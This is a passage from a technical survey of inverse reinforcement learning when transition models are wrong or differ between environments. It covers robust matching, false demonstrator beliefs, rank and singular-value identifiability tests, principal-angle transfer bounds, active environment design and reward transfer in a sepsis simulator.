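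The bound assumes that the learner can match the expert's state visits. Suppose a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 for the expert but only 0.6 for the learner, while a2 leads there with probability 0.5 for both. An expert that always takes a1 visits state 1 more often than the learner can under any policy. Viano and colleagues give a rank condition that is intended to be necessary and sufficient for matching to be possible. But it only checks whether certain linear equations have a solution. They do in this example, but the solution assigns "probability" 4 to a1 and −3 to a2. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and one also has to check that the probabilities are non-negative.

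Their robust algorithm trains the learner against an opponent that may replace the learner's dynamics P with any mixture αP + (1 − α)P′, where P′ is arbitrary. The learner looks for a policy that still matches the expert's visits under the worst such mixture. The algorithm needs no access to other environments because it treats the problem as a two-player game in which the opponent sometimes chooses the action. In experiments on finite and continuous tasks with linear and nonlinear rewards, the robust version performed more stably under mismatch than the standard one.

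The user still has to choose α without knowing the expert's dynamics. The set of mixtures is smaller than the set of all dynamics whose row error is at most 2(1 − α), although Viano and colleagues equate the two. If the learner's probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and the expert's are (0.9, 0.1), the row error is 0.6, which suggests α = 0.7. But with α = 0.7, every mixture gives the second state a probability of at least 0.28, above the expert's 0.1. To include the expert's dynamics, α must be 0.25 or lower, which gives the opponent far more power and makes the learner much more cautious.

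### A demonstrator with false beliefs

A demonstrator may share the learner's environment but misunderstand it. Suppose a commuter chooses between a bridge and a tunnel, each of which gets her to work on time on 90 per cent of days. She is soft-optimal with λ = 0.1, gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time, and takes the tunnel 73 per cent of the time. This frequency implies that she values the tunnel 0.1 more than the bridge, and there are at least two possible explanations for the difference.

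- She knows that both routes are equally reliable, but dislikes the bridge by 0.1.
- She has nothing against the bridge, but believes it gets her to work on time on only 80 per cent of days.

Both explanations predict the same choices for as long as her beliefs don't change. The difference matters when someone else acts on the inferred reward. If roadworks reduce the tunnel's reliability to 85 per cent, a navigation system based on the first explanation will still send her through the tunnel, since 0.85 is more than 0.9 − 0.1. If the second explanation is right, the bridge is better by 0.05.

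The ambiguity is just as complete in longer tasks. For a soft-optimal expert and any belief P̃ about the dynamics, the earlier formula for compatible rewards gives a reward r(s,a) under which the observed behaviour is soft-optimal given that belief. Changing the belief changes the reward by the discounted difference in the predicted value of the next state. Without restrictions on the reward, behaviour in a single environment can therefore never refute a belief about the dynamics.

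A demonstrator who seems to hold a false belief may instead have information that the learner lacks. For example, a commuter who avoids the bridge may have heard about an accident on the radio. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, such private information accounts for seemingly random choices.

### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

Any method that infers both the demonstrator's reward and their beliefs about the dynamics needs evidence or assumptions beyond the observed behaviour. Economists usually assume that beliefs are correct, which removes the ambiguity but also rules out the possibility that the commuter is wrong about the bridge.

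*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman et al., 2016) fits a reward and a transition model together. The recorded transitions show where actions led, and the expert's choices provide more evidence about the dynamics, because an expert is unlikely to choose an action that leads somewhere bad. This helps when the demonstrations contain few examples of an action. But the choices reflect the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, so they are evidence about the true dynamics only to the extent that those beliefs are correct.

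Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow people to have false beliefs about the dynamics. They first observe people on tasks with known rewards and estimate the dynamics that would make their actions nearly optimal. They then use these estimated beliefs to infer what a person wants on a new task. The method assumes that people hold the same beliefs in both kinds of task and act almost optimally on them. A researcher who knew that the commuter cared only about arriving on time could infer from the 73 per cent that she believed the difference was 10 percentage points.

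Knowing the reward doesn't remove all the ambiguity. With three states and two actions, an unrestricted belief about the transitions has 12 free parameters, but the policy on one task provides only 3 numbers. The researcher therefore needs at least four tasks with different known rewards, or a simpler form for the beliefs.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to recover the correct reward. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning a reward and a model of the demonstrator at the same time from the same behaviour. A learner that prefers the simplest combination of the two always faces degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the reward wrong. Shah and colleagues tried learning the demonstrator's biases and the reward in separate steps, and reported considerable practical difficulties.

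### Reading dynamics from a value function

A value function contains more information about the dynamics than behaviour does. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, shows how to extract it when transitions are deterministic and the reward and discount factor are known. If action a leads from s to s′, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a))/γ.

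One computes the right-hand side and looks for the state with that value. This works only if different states have different values. Adamczyk therefore assumes that the values of any two states differ by more than δ, and proves that approximate values still identify every next state if their error ε satisfies

ε < δ/(2/γ + 2).

The computed right-hand side is off by at most ε/γ and the listed value of the correct state by at most ε, so the two differ by at most ε + ε/γ. Any other state's listed value differs from the computed one by more than δ − ε − ε/γ. The correct state is therefore the closest match whenever ε + ε/γ ≤ δ − ε − ε/γ, which the condition on ε ensures. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the condition requires the values to be accurate to within about 0.024.

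Adamczyk tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with four actions, using 20 random reward functions for each value of δ. With precise value functions, the method predicted every next state correctly, and the results with less precise value functions agreed with the theorem.

The requirement on δ becomes harder to meet as the number of states grows. If n states have values within a range of length L, the smallest gap is at most L/(n − 1). With 1,001 states and a range of 10, δ is below 0.01 and the values must be accurate to within about 0.0024. States that are symmetric under the reward have identical values, so even exact values would not distinguish them. Adamczyk suggests combining value functions for several different rewards, each of which rules out some of the remaining states.

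This method recovers the dynamics used to compute the value function. If an agent learned its values in a faulty simulator, the method returns the simulator's transitions, which is useful for finding out what the agent assumes. It doesn't solve the joint problem, though. An error of up to e in the assumed reward adds up to e/γ to the error of the right-hand side, so the condition becomes ε + (ε + e)/γ < δ/2. A soft-optimal demonstrator's choices also reveal only Q(s,a) − V(s), not the values themselves, so a researcher with only demonstrations can't apply the method directly.

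### Diagnostics

A wrong model can fit the demonstrations perfectly, so a good fit in the original environment is weak evidence that the model is right. The researcher needs tests in which a wrong model and a right one make different predictions.

**Held-out environments.** Suppose a soft-optimal expert in the original three-state example has reward (1, 2, 0) and takes a1 71 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes transition probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for a2 can explain this by keeping the state rewards and adding a penalty of 0.18 for a2. If the environment then changes so that a2 has the same effects as a1, and both the expert and the learner know this, the expert will choose each action half the time, but the learner will predict 86 per cent for a1. A few dozen of the expert's decisions in the new environment are enough to expose the error.

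The new environment has to change the consequences that the model may have wrong. If the researcher leaves a2 unchanged and only adds an action that always leads to state 2, the learner's predictions remain exactly right, because the penalty still cancels the model error. A failed prediction also doesn't show whether the faulty assumption is about the transition model, the demonstrator's beliefs or the form of the reward.

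The researcher can ask the commuter how often the bridge gets her to work on time. An answer of 90 per cent supports the first explanation, and 80 per cent supports the second. Her answer has to be fairly precise, since an error of 5 percentage points changes the inferred dislike of the bridge by 0.05, which is half of the effect. People may also act on beliefs that differ from the ones they report. A stronger test is to show her the true record and watch what she does. If she believes the record and was only misinformed, she should start using both routes equally. If she dislikes the bridge, her choices should stay the same.

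**Sensitivity to plausible models.** When neither test is possible, the researcher can recompute the reward under every model that seems plausible and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Suppose the demonstrator is exactly optimal and always takes a1, whose effects are known, and that a2 leads to the three states with probabilities (0.3, x, 0.7 − x), where x is between 0.3 and 0.5. The reward (1, 0, 0) has a product of 0.3 for every x, so it is always feasible. The product is 0.9 − 2x for (1, 2, 0), which is feasible only if x is at most 0.45, and 2x − 0.9 for (1, 0, 2), which is feasible only if x is at least 0.45.

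Because the products are linear in x, a reward that is feasible under the two extreme models is feasible under every model in between, so only those two need checking. This shortcut fails if a1 is also uncertain, since its probabilities enter the constraint vectors through the inverse matrix as well. The range must also contain the true model, so it should account for possible errors in the simulator as well as sampling error, for example by including models built by other people or from other data.

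## Choosing environments so that the recovered reward transfers

A researcher who controls the environment can change its dynamics to collect demonstrations that rule out rewards the original demonstrations left possible. The earlier rank test checks whether demonstrations from two soft-optimal experts in different environments determine their shared reward up to a constant. But the test assumes exact transition probabilities, and it almost always passes when they are estimated.

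### Ranks computed from estimates

Let A be the matrix in this test, where each action a contributes a row of two blocks, I − γ1P¹_a and I − γ2P²_a. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when A has rank 2n − 1, because its null space then contains only the direction for that constant. A has lower rank only if the transition probabilities satisfy certain exact equations, which estimation errors almost always break.

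*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) illustrates this with an example that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, both actions lead to state 1 with probability 0.75 from either state. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking a1 in state 1 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.25 + κ.

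If κ = 0, actions have no effect on the next state in either environment, so soft-optimal experts choose at random whenever their reward depends only on the state. A then has rank 2, one short of the required 3. But if the learner estimates the probability for a1 in state 1 of the second environment as 0.26 instead of 0.25, the estimated matrix has rank 3, and the reward seems identifiable. Only a constant reward explains the random choices under the estimated model, so the learner returns a constant reward as the unique answer, even if the experts receive a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1.

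### Theorem 8: a singular value instead of a rank

Rolland and colleagues address this problem in their Theorem 8, which measures how close A comes to losing another direction. The singular values of a matrix describe how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions, and its spectral norm is the largest of them. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of Â, the matrix built from the estimates. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) Let ε be an upper limit on the spectral norm of P̂_a − P_a for every action in both environments. The true matrix has rank 2n − 1 if

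σ > ε √(2k) max(γ1, γ2).

The theorem's statement calls σ an eigenvalue, but A is generally not square, and the proof uses singular values. By Weyl's inequality, replacing A with Â changes each singular value by at most the spectral norm of Â − A. This difference consists of 2k blocks, each with norm at most ε max(γ1, γ2), so its norm is at most √(2k) ε max(γ1, γ2). If σ exceeds this bound, the second smallest singular value of A can't be zero.

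In the two-state example with κ = 0.1, σ is about 0.0148 for the exact matrices. The multiplier on the right is √4 × 0.9 = 1.8, so ε must be below 0.0082. If both rows of a two-state matrix are wrong by η, the spectral norm of the error is 2η, so the learner must estimate every transition probability to within about 0.004. Rolland and colleagues also bound the number of samples, which grows as 1/ε². By their formula, reaching this accuracy with 95 per cent confidence in any one environment takes about 130,000 observations of each action there.

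The theorem also rules out the false pass. The single wrong row gives ε = 0.014 and a threshold of 0.025. With κ = 0 and an estimate of 0.26, σ is only about 0.0014, so the test correctly fails. But failing doesn't prove that the reward is unidentifiable, because the model may just be too inaccurate for the test to settle the question.

Passing the test also does not make the recovered reward accurate. The learner solves linear equations for the experts' value functions, which can amplify errors in the observed log-probabilities by a factor of up to 1/σ, or about 68 here. For example, with λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, misjudging the second expert's log-odds between the two actions in state 1 by 0.01 shifts the inferred difference between the states' rewards by about 0.1.

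### How σ compares with β

Both σ and β measure distance from failure. β is the distance from the origin to the hull of the constraint vectors, and σ is the spectral-norm distance from Â to the nearest matrix of rank 2n − 2 or less. A learner can therefore treat σ as a second margin and subtract the effect of transition error from it before trusting the result.

If the margin β is large enough, a reward that fits an exactly optimal expert under the estimated model also fits that expert under the true model, though it may not be the intended reward. If the margin σ is large enough, two soft-optimal experts determine the intended reward up to a constant. A researcher can compute σ while planning the experiment because it depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, whereas β depends on which actions the demonstrator takes.

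One margin can be large while the other is zero. Two copies of the original three-state example each have β = 0.3, but together they give σ = 0 because the second copy adds no information. In the two-state example with κ = 0.1, σ is positive, but β is zero in both environments because the two actions have identical effects in state 2.

### Transfer without full identification

Full identification is more than a researcher needs if the reward will be used in only one new environment. What matters then is whether the remaining ambiguity affects behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a rank condition. Let A₂ be the matrix for the two demonstration environments, and let A₃ be the larger matrix that also requires the reward to be consistent with an expert in the third. Every reward that fits the first two experts gives the right soft-optimal policy in the third environment if and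 only if

rank(A₂) = rank(A₃) − n.

The two experts' demonstrations fail to rule out exactly those reward changes that are potential shaping in both of their environments. Such a change is harmless in the third environment if it is potential shaping there too. Because I − γ₃P³_a is invertible, at most one potential function in the third environment can produce a given change. The kernel of A₃ therefore can't have a larger dimension than the kernel of A₂, and the dimensions are equal only when all the changes are harmless. These dimensions are 3n − rank(A₃) and 2n − rank(A₂), and setting them equal gives the condition.

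The original and modified three-state examples, which differ only in where a2 leads from state 2, don't identify the reward because they leave open shaping terms built from multiples of w = (1, 1, 0). In both environments, a2 leads from state 2 to state 1 or 2 with a total probability of 0.7. If the third environment changes only how this 0.7 is divided between the two states, every compatible reward transfers. If a2 instead has probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) from state 2, the total is 0.8 and transfer fails. For example, a candidate that contains ten times the shaping term gives a2 an unintended bonus of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 in state 2.

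The condition holds in some environments with exogenous variables, where no number of experts can identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested a 100-cell grid where wind from one of four directions pushes the agent one extra cell. Once they had four experts under different wind distributions, further experts added nothing, and the reward transferred to an arbitrary wind distribution. In their corporate investment model, rewards fitted to environments with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 transferred to one with shocks of size 0.6.

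This test is also misleading when the matrices are estimated. If noise raises the rank of A₂ to 2n − 1, the condition holds automatically. Theorem 8 gives a safeguard only when the true rank is 2n − 1, and in that case the researcher doesn't need the weaker condition.

### Angles between subspaces of rewards

Because demonstrations are also inexact, a pair of environments can pass the rank test, even with perfect transition models, and still leave the learner with a badly wrong reward. In the two-state example, suppose λ = 1, the experts' reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, and the learner recovers the negative of this reward. The first expert is exactly soft-optimal under the recovered reward because actions have no effect in its environment. With κ = 0.1, the second expert falls short of the optimum under that reward by only about 0.013. It takes a1 in state 1 about 48 per cent of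 the time, compared with 52 per cent under the reversed reward, so distinguishing the two rates with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,200 decisions in that state.

Now put an agent with the reversed reward in a new environment where a1 keeps it in state 1 and every other choice leads to state 2. It takes a1 in state 1 about 96 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2 under the experts' reward, including the entropy bonus. (The published formula for the new environment names the wrong state, but the figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

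Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with a measure of how different the two environments are. The potential shaping terms of an environment form an n-dimensional subspace of the nk-dimensional space of rewards. The rank condition requires the two environments' subspaces to share only the constant rewards. If the subspaces nearly share another direction, a small error in the demonstrations can cause a large error in the recovered reward along that direction.

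Principal angles measure this closeness. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. It is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ, is the smallest such angle when both vectors must be perpendicular to the constants. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

Their bound starts from the distance d between two rewards after removing potential shaping in a given environment. For soft-optimal behaviour, an agent that optimises one reward has a loss under the other of at least ½cd² and at most ½Cd², where c and C are positive constants that depend on the problem. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is therefore within √(2ε̂/c) of the intended one in each environment. Each of these limits allows a strip of rewards around the intended one, and by trigonometry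 the overlap of the two strips extends at most √(2ε̂/c)/sin(θ/2), ignoring constants. Using the upper bound on the loss in the new environment gives

loss ≤ (C/c) ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

This holds in every environment with the same states and actions. In the two-state example with κ = 0.1, θ is 3.8 degrees, and dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the experts' shortfall by about 900. If the researcher can raise κ to its maximum of 0.75, θ grows to about 36 degrees and the multiplier falls to about 11.

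The ratio C/c makes the guarantee much weaker. For the usual entropy bonus, the published constant contains the factors k^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)) and exp(2R_max/(λ(1 − γ))), which are 4,096 and about 485 million in the example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their result as a sufficient condition for the worst case. The angle is more useful for comparing possible experiments than for predicting the loss. Estimated dynamics are good enough for that comparison, because the error in sin θ is at most proportional to the spectral norm of the transition error.

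For a single expert, they also bound the loss in a nearby environment by 2C times the larger of 2ε̂/c and D² sin²θ_max, where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments and D is the greatest distance between any two permitted rewards. Requiring D to be finite excludes the arbitrarily large rewards that Skalse and Abate's impossibility theorem relies on. All these results require a soft-optimal expert, because without the entropy bonus, near-optimality no longer implies that the recovered reward is close to the intended one.

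### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations usually take more effort to obtain than changes to the environment, such as moving an obstacle or adjusting the friction in a simulator. A learner can therefore save effort by choosing the environment for the expert's next demonstration. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one where uncertainty about the reward would cause the greatest loss. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over state-only rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average loss across these rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is highest. If the minimum loss is zero in every available environment, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them.

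An experiment tested this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. By moving obstacles between rounds, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two trajectories each.

The benefit of choosing the environments was less clear in continuous control, where they used an approximate version of the method. On test environments the learner had never seen, where 100 means expert performance, this version scored 71 in a continuous maze and 69 with a simulated swimmer, compared with 53 in both for a random choice of demonstration environments. With two other simulated bodies, random choice scored slightly higher, 56 to 52 and 40 to 35, but these differences were within the noise. On all four tasks, both ways of picking environments scored higher than the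 same kind of reward learning in a single environment, although random choice was only one point ahead in the maze. With the swimmer, however, two methods that simply imitated the expert from one environment scored much higher than both, at 110 and 130.

### Curvature as information

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give an active method with a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum w·f(s,a) of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known λ. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment from a finite set and sees m expert trajectories of H steps. It aims to minimise its largest loss across the environments in the set.

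They measure information by the curvature of the optimal soft value as a function of the weights w. The slope of this function gives the expert's average feature totals, so its curvature shows how quickly behaviour changes with the weights. If the curvature is zero in some direction, changing the weights in that direction doesn't affect behaviour, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the component of the weights in that direction.

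For a single choice between two actions, the curvature along the difference in their rewards is π(a1)π(a2)/λ. With λ = 0.1, it is 2.5 when the expert is indifferent, 0.59 when the expert takes the better action 94 per cent of the time, and 0.003 when it does so 99.97 per cent of the time. This matches the earlier finding that a decisive expert's preferences are harder to measure.

Let G_P be the matrix of these curvatures in environment P, and let G be the sum of the matrices from all rounds so far. The learner's information gain from P is the largest value of

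(uᵀG_P u)/(uᵀG u)

over all directions u that the set can identify. A high ratio means that behaviour in P is sensitive to some combination of weights that the learner knows little about. If the learner's error in the weights is e, its loss in P is roughly ½eᵀG_P e, which is at most the gain times ½eᵀGe. The demonstrations keep eᵀGe small, so the loss can be large only where the gain is. The learner therefore asks for its next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain.

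For example, suppose environment A has curvature 1 in one direction and environment B has curvature 0.1 in another. After ten rounds in A and one in B, another round in A would increase the information in A's direction by 10%, while another round in B would double the information in B's direction. The rule selects B, although each round there adds less information in absolute terms.

Curvature depends on the expert's weights, so the learner needs a reasonable estimate of them before it can apply the rule. During a warm-up, it always chooses one of the environments it has used least. The warm-up ends when the accumulated curvature in every identifiable direction exceeds a threshold, which grows with the fourth power of H and shrinks as m grows. The learner can't compute the exact stopping point because it depends on the unknown weights.

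### An error of order 1/n

After the warm-up, each round in an environment with gain g multiplies the determinant of G, taken over the d identifiable directions, by at least 1 + g. The logarithm of this determinant can grow by only about d log n over n rounds, so the average gain is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Gains never increase as G accumulates, so the largest remaining gain and the worst loss must fall at the same rate.

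Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in every environment in the set is at most of order

d⋆d/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors, where d⋆ is an effective dimension that also accounts for noise in the expert's trajectories. The result requires the warm-up to take no more than half the rounds and m to be at most d⋆H²/λ. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the learner instead cycles through the set forever, their analysis replaces d with the number of environments. A set of 100 with only one informative environment shows why, since cycling then wastes 99 rounds out of every 100.

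The loss in an environment outside the set has an additional term that doesn't shrink with n. This term depends on that environment's curvature in directions that can't be identified from any environment in the set. Only a better set of environments can reduce this bias.

### What active selection saved

In one experiment, each learner had a set of 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues used principal angles to control how well rewards transferred within each set. When the environments were equivalent, the choice of environment made no difference. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, for two kinds of more varied sets.

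| How the learner chose | Uniformly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Largest gain, after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active selection helps most when some environments are much more informative than others. In uniformly diverse sets, each environment is used about equally often under the selection rule, and most of the benefit comes from using more than one environment.

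The largest saving was on a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. The version with a warm-up, which took a third of the budget, caught up only after about 60 trajectories.

The rule often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert moves at random in such a maze if it is open, which shows that the squares it can reach all have the same reward. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues tends to avoid these mazes because a learner can lose little reward in them. Real people might give up or search systematically instead, and their demonstrations would then lead to the wrong conclusion about the reward. Villin and colleagues do extend their guarantee to experts that depart from the model, with an added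 error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need to choose the next environment. At round t, the older one solves a number of control problems proportional to t times the number of environments. The newer one reuses policies that it already computed when estimating the reward.

However, the guarantee assumes that the learner can compute soft-optimal behaviour exactly in every environment. As in the rank test, an inexact transition model can make demonstrations appear informative when they aren't. In the two-state example, if the true κ is 0 but the learner's model has κ = 0.01, the learner calculates a small curvature along the difference between the states' rewards. Because the rule compares ratios, it may keep selecting the second environment even though demonstrations there can't reveal this difference. Applying the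 test in Theorem 8 to the available pairs first would show which apparent differences are too small to trust.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Sometimes the researcher can't choose the environments and may have demonstrations only from a source environment, with ordinary transition data from the target environment where the agent will act. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how errors carry over from the source to the target. They make assumptions that remove the ambiguity in the reward. In their experiment, for instance, they fix the reward of an anchor action, as in the method that Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar.

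The obvious approach has two stages. The learner first solves a Bellman equation in the source to recover the reward, then treats this reward as correct and solves a second Bellman equation in the target. Three errors reach the target values:

- error in the source transition model, which changes the recovered reward
- the source residual, meaning the amount by which the fitted solution fails to satisfy the estimated source equation
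- error in the target transition model

The coupled minimax approach solves both equations as one optimisation problem, in which a second set of functions is used to find the largest violations of either equation. To first order, this cancels the effect of the source residual. An error in the fitted source solution shifts the reward used in the target, but it also leaves a residual in the source equation. The joint solution uses that residual to measure the shift and correct for it.

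The errors in both transition models remain. In the source, the error is the difference between the two models' predictions of the next value, as in the earlier formula for a feasible reward. Solving the source equation can multiply this error by up to about 1/(1 − γ), and solving the target equation can multiply it again by a similar factor. With γ = 0.9 in both environments, each factor can be as large as about 10. Coupling therefore helps a learner that has solved the source equation poorly, but it can't correct a biased source simulator or a wrong anchor.

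Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on synthetic patients in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They created the target by changing the clinical dynamics. The learner received 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, each 20 steps long. At the lowest target temperature, coupling reduced the squared error of the target Q-values from 5.4 to 3.2 and that of the state values from 83 to 6.7. Coupling's advantage was greatest when source data were scarce.

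The resulting treatment policy barely improved. Its regret (its loss compared with the best policy) fell from 0.171 to 0.168. The improvement was about 4 per cent at a middle temperature and 1 per cent at the highest. One likely reason is that errors raising all the Q-values in a state equally make the value estimate worse without changing which treatment looks best.

A variant of the coupled method, which starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction, estimated the target values about as well. But the squared error of its recovered reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage approach and 4.8 for full coupling. The variant therefore gave the least accurate estimate of what the doctors were trying to achieve, even though its policy was as good as the fully coupled method's.
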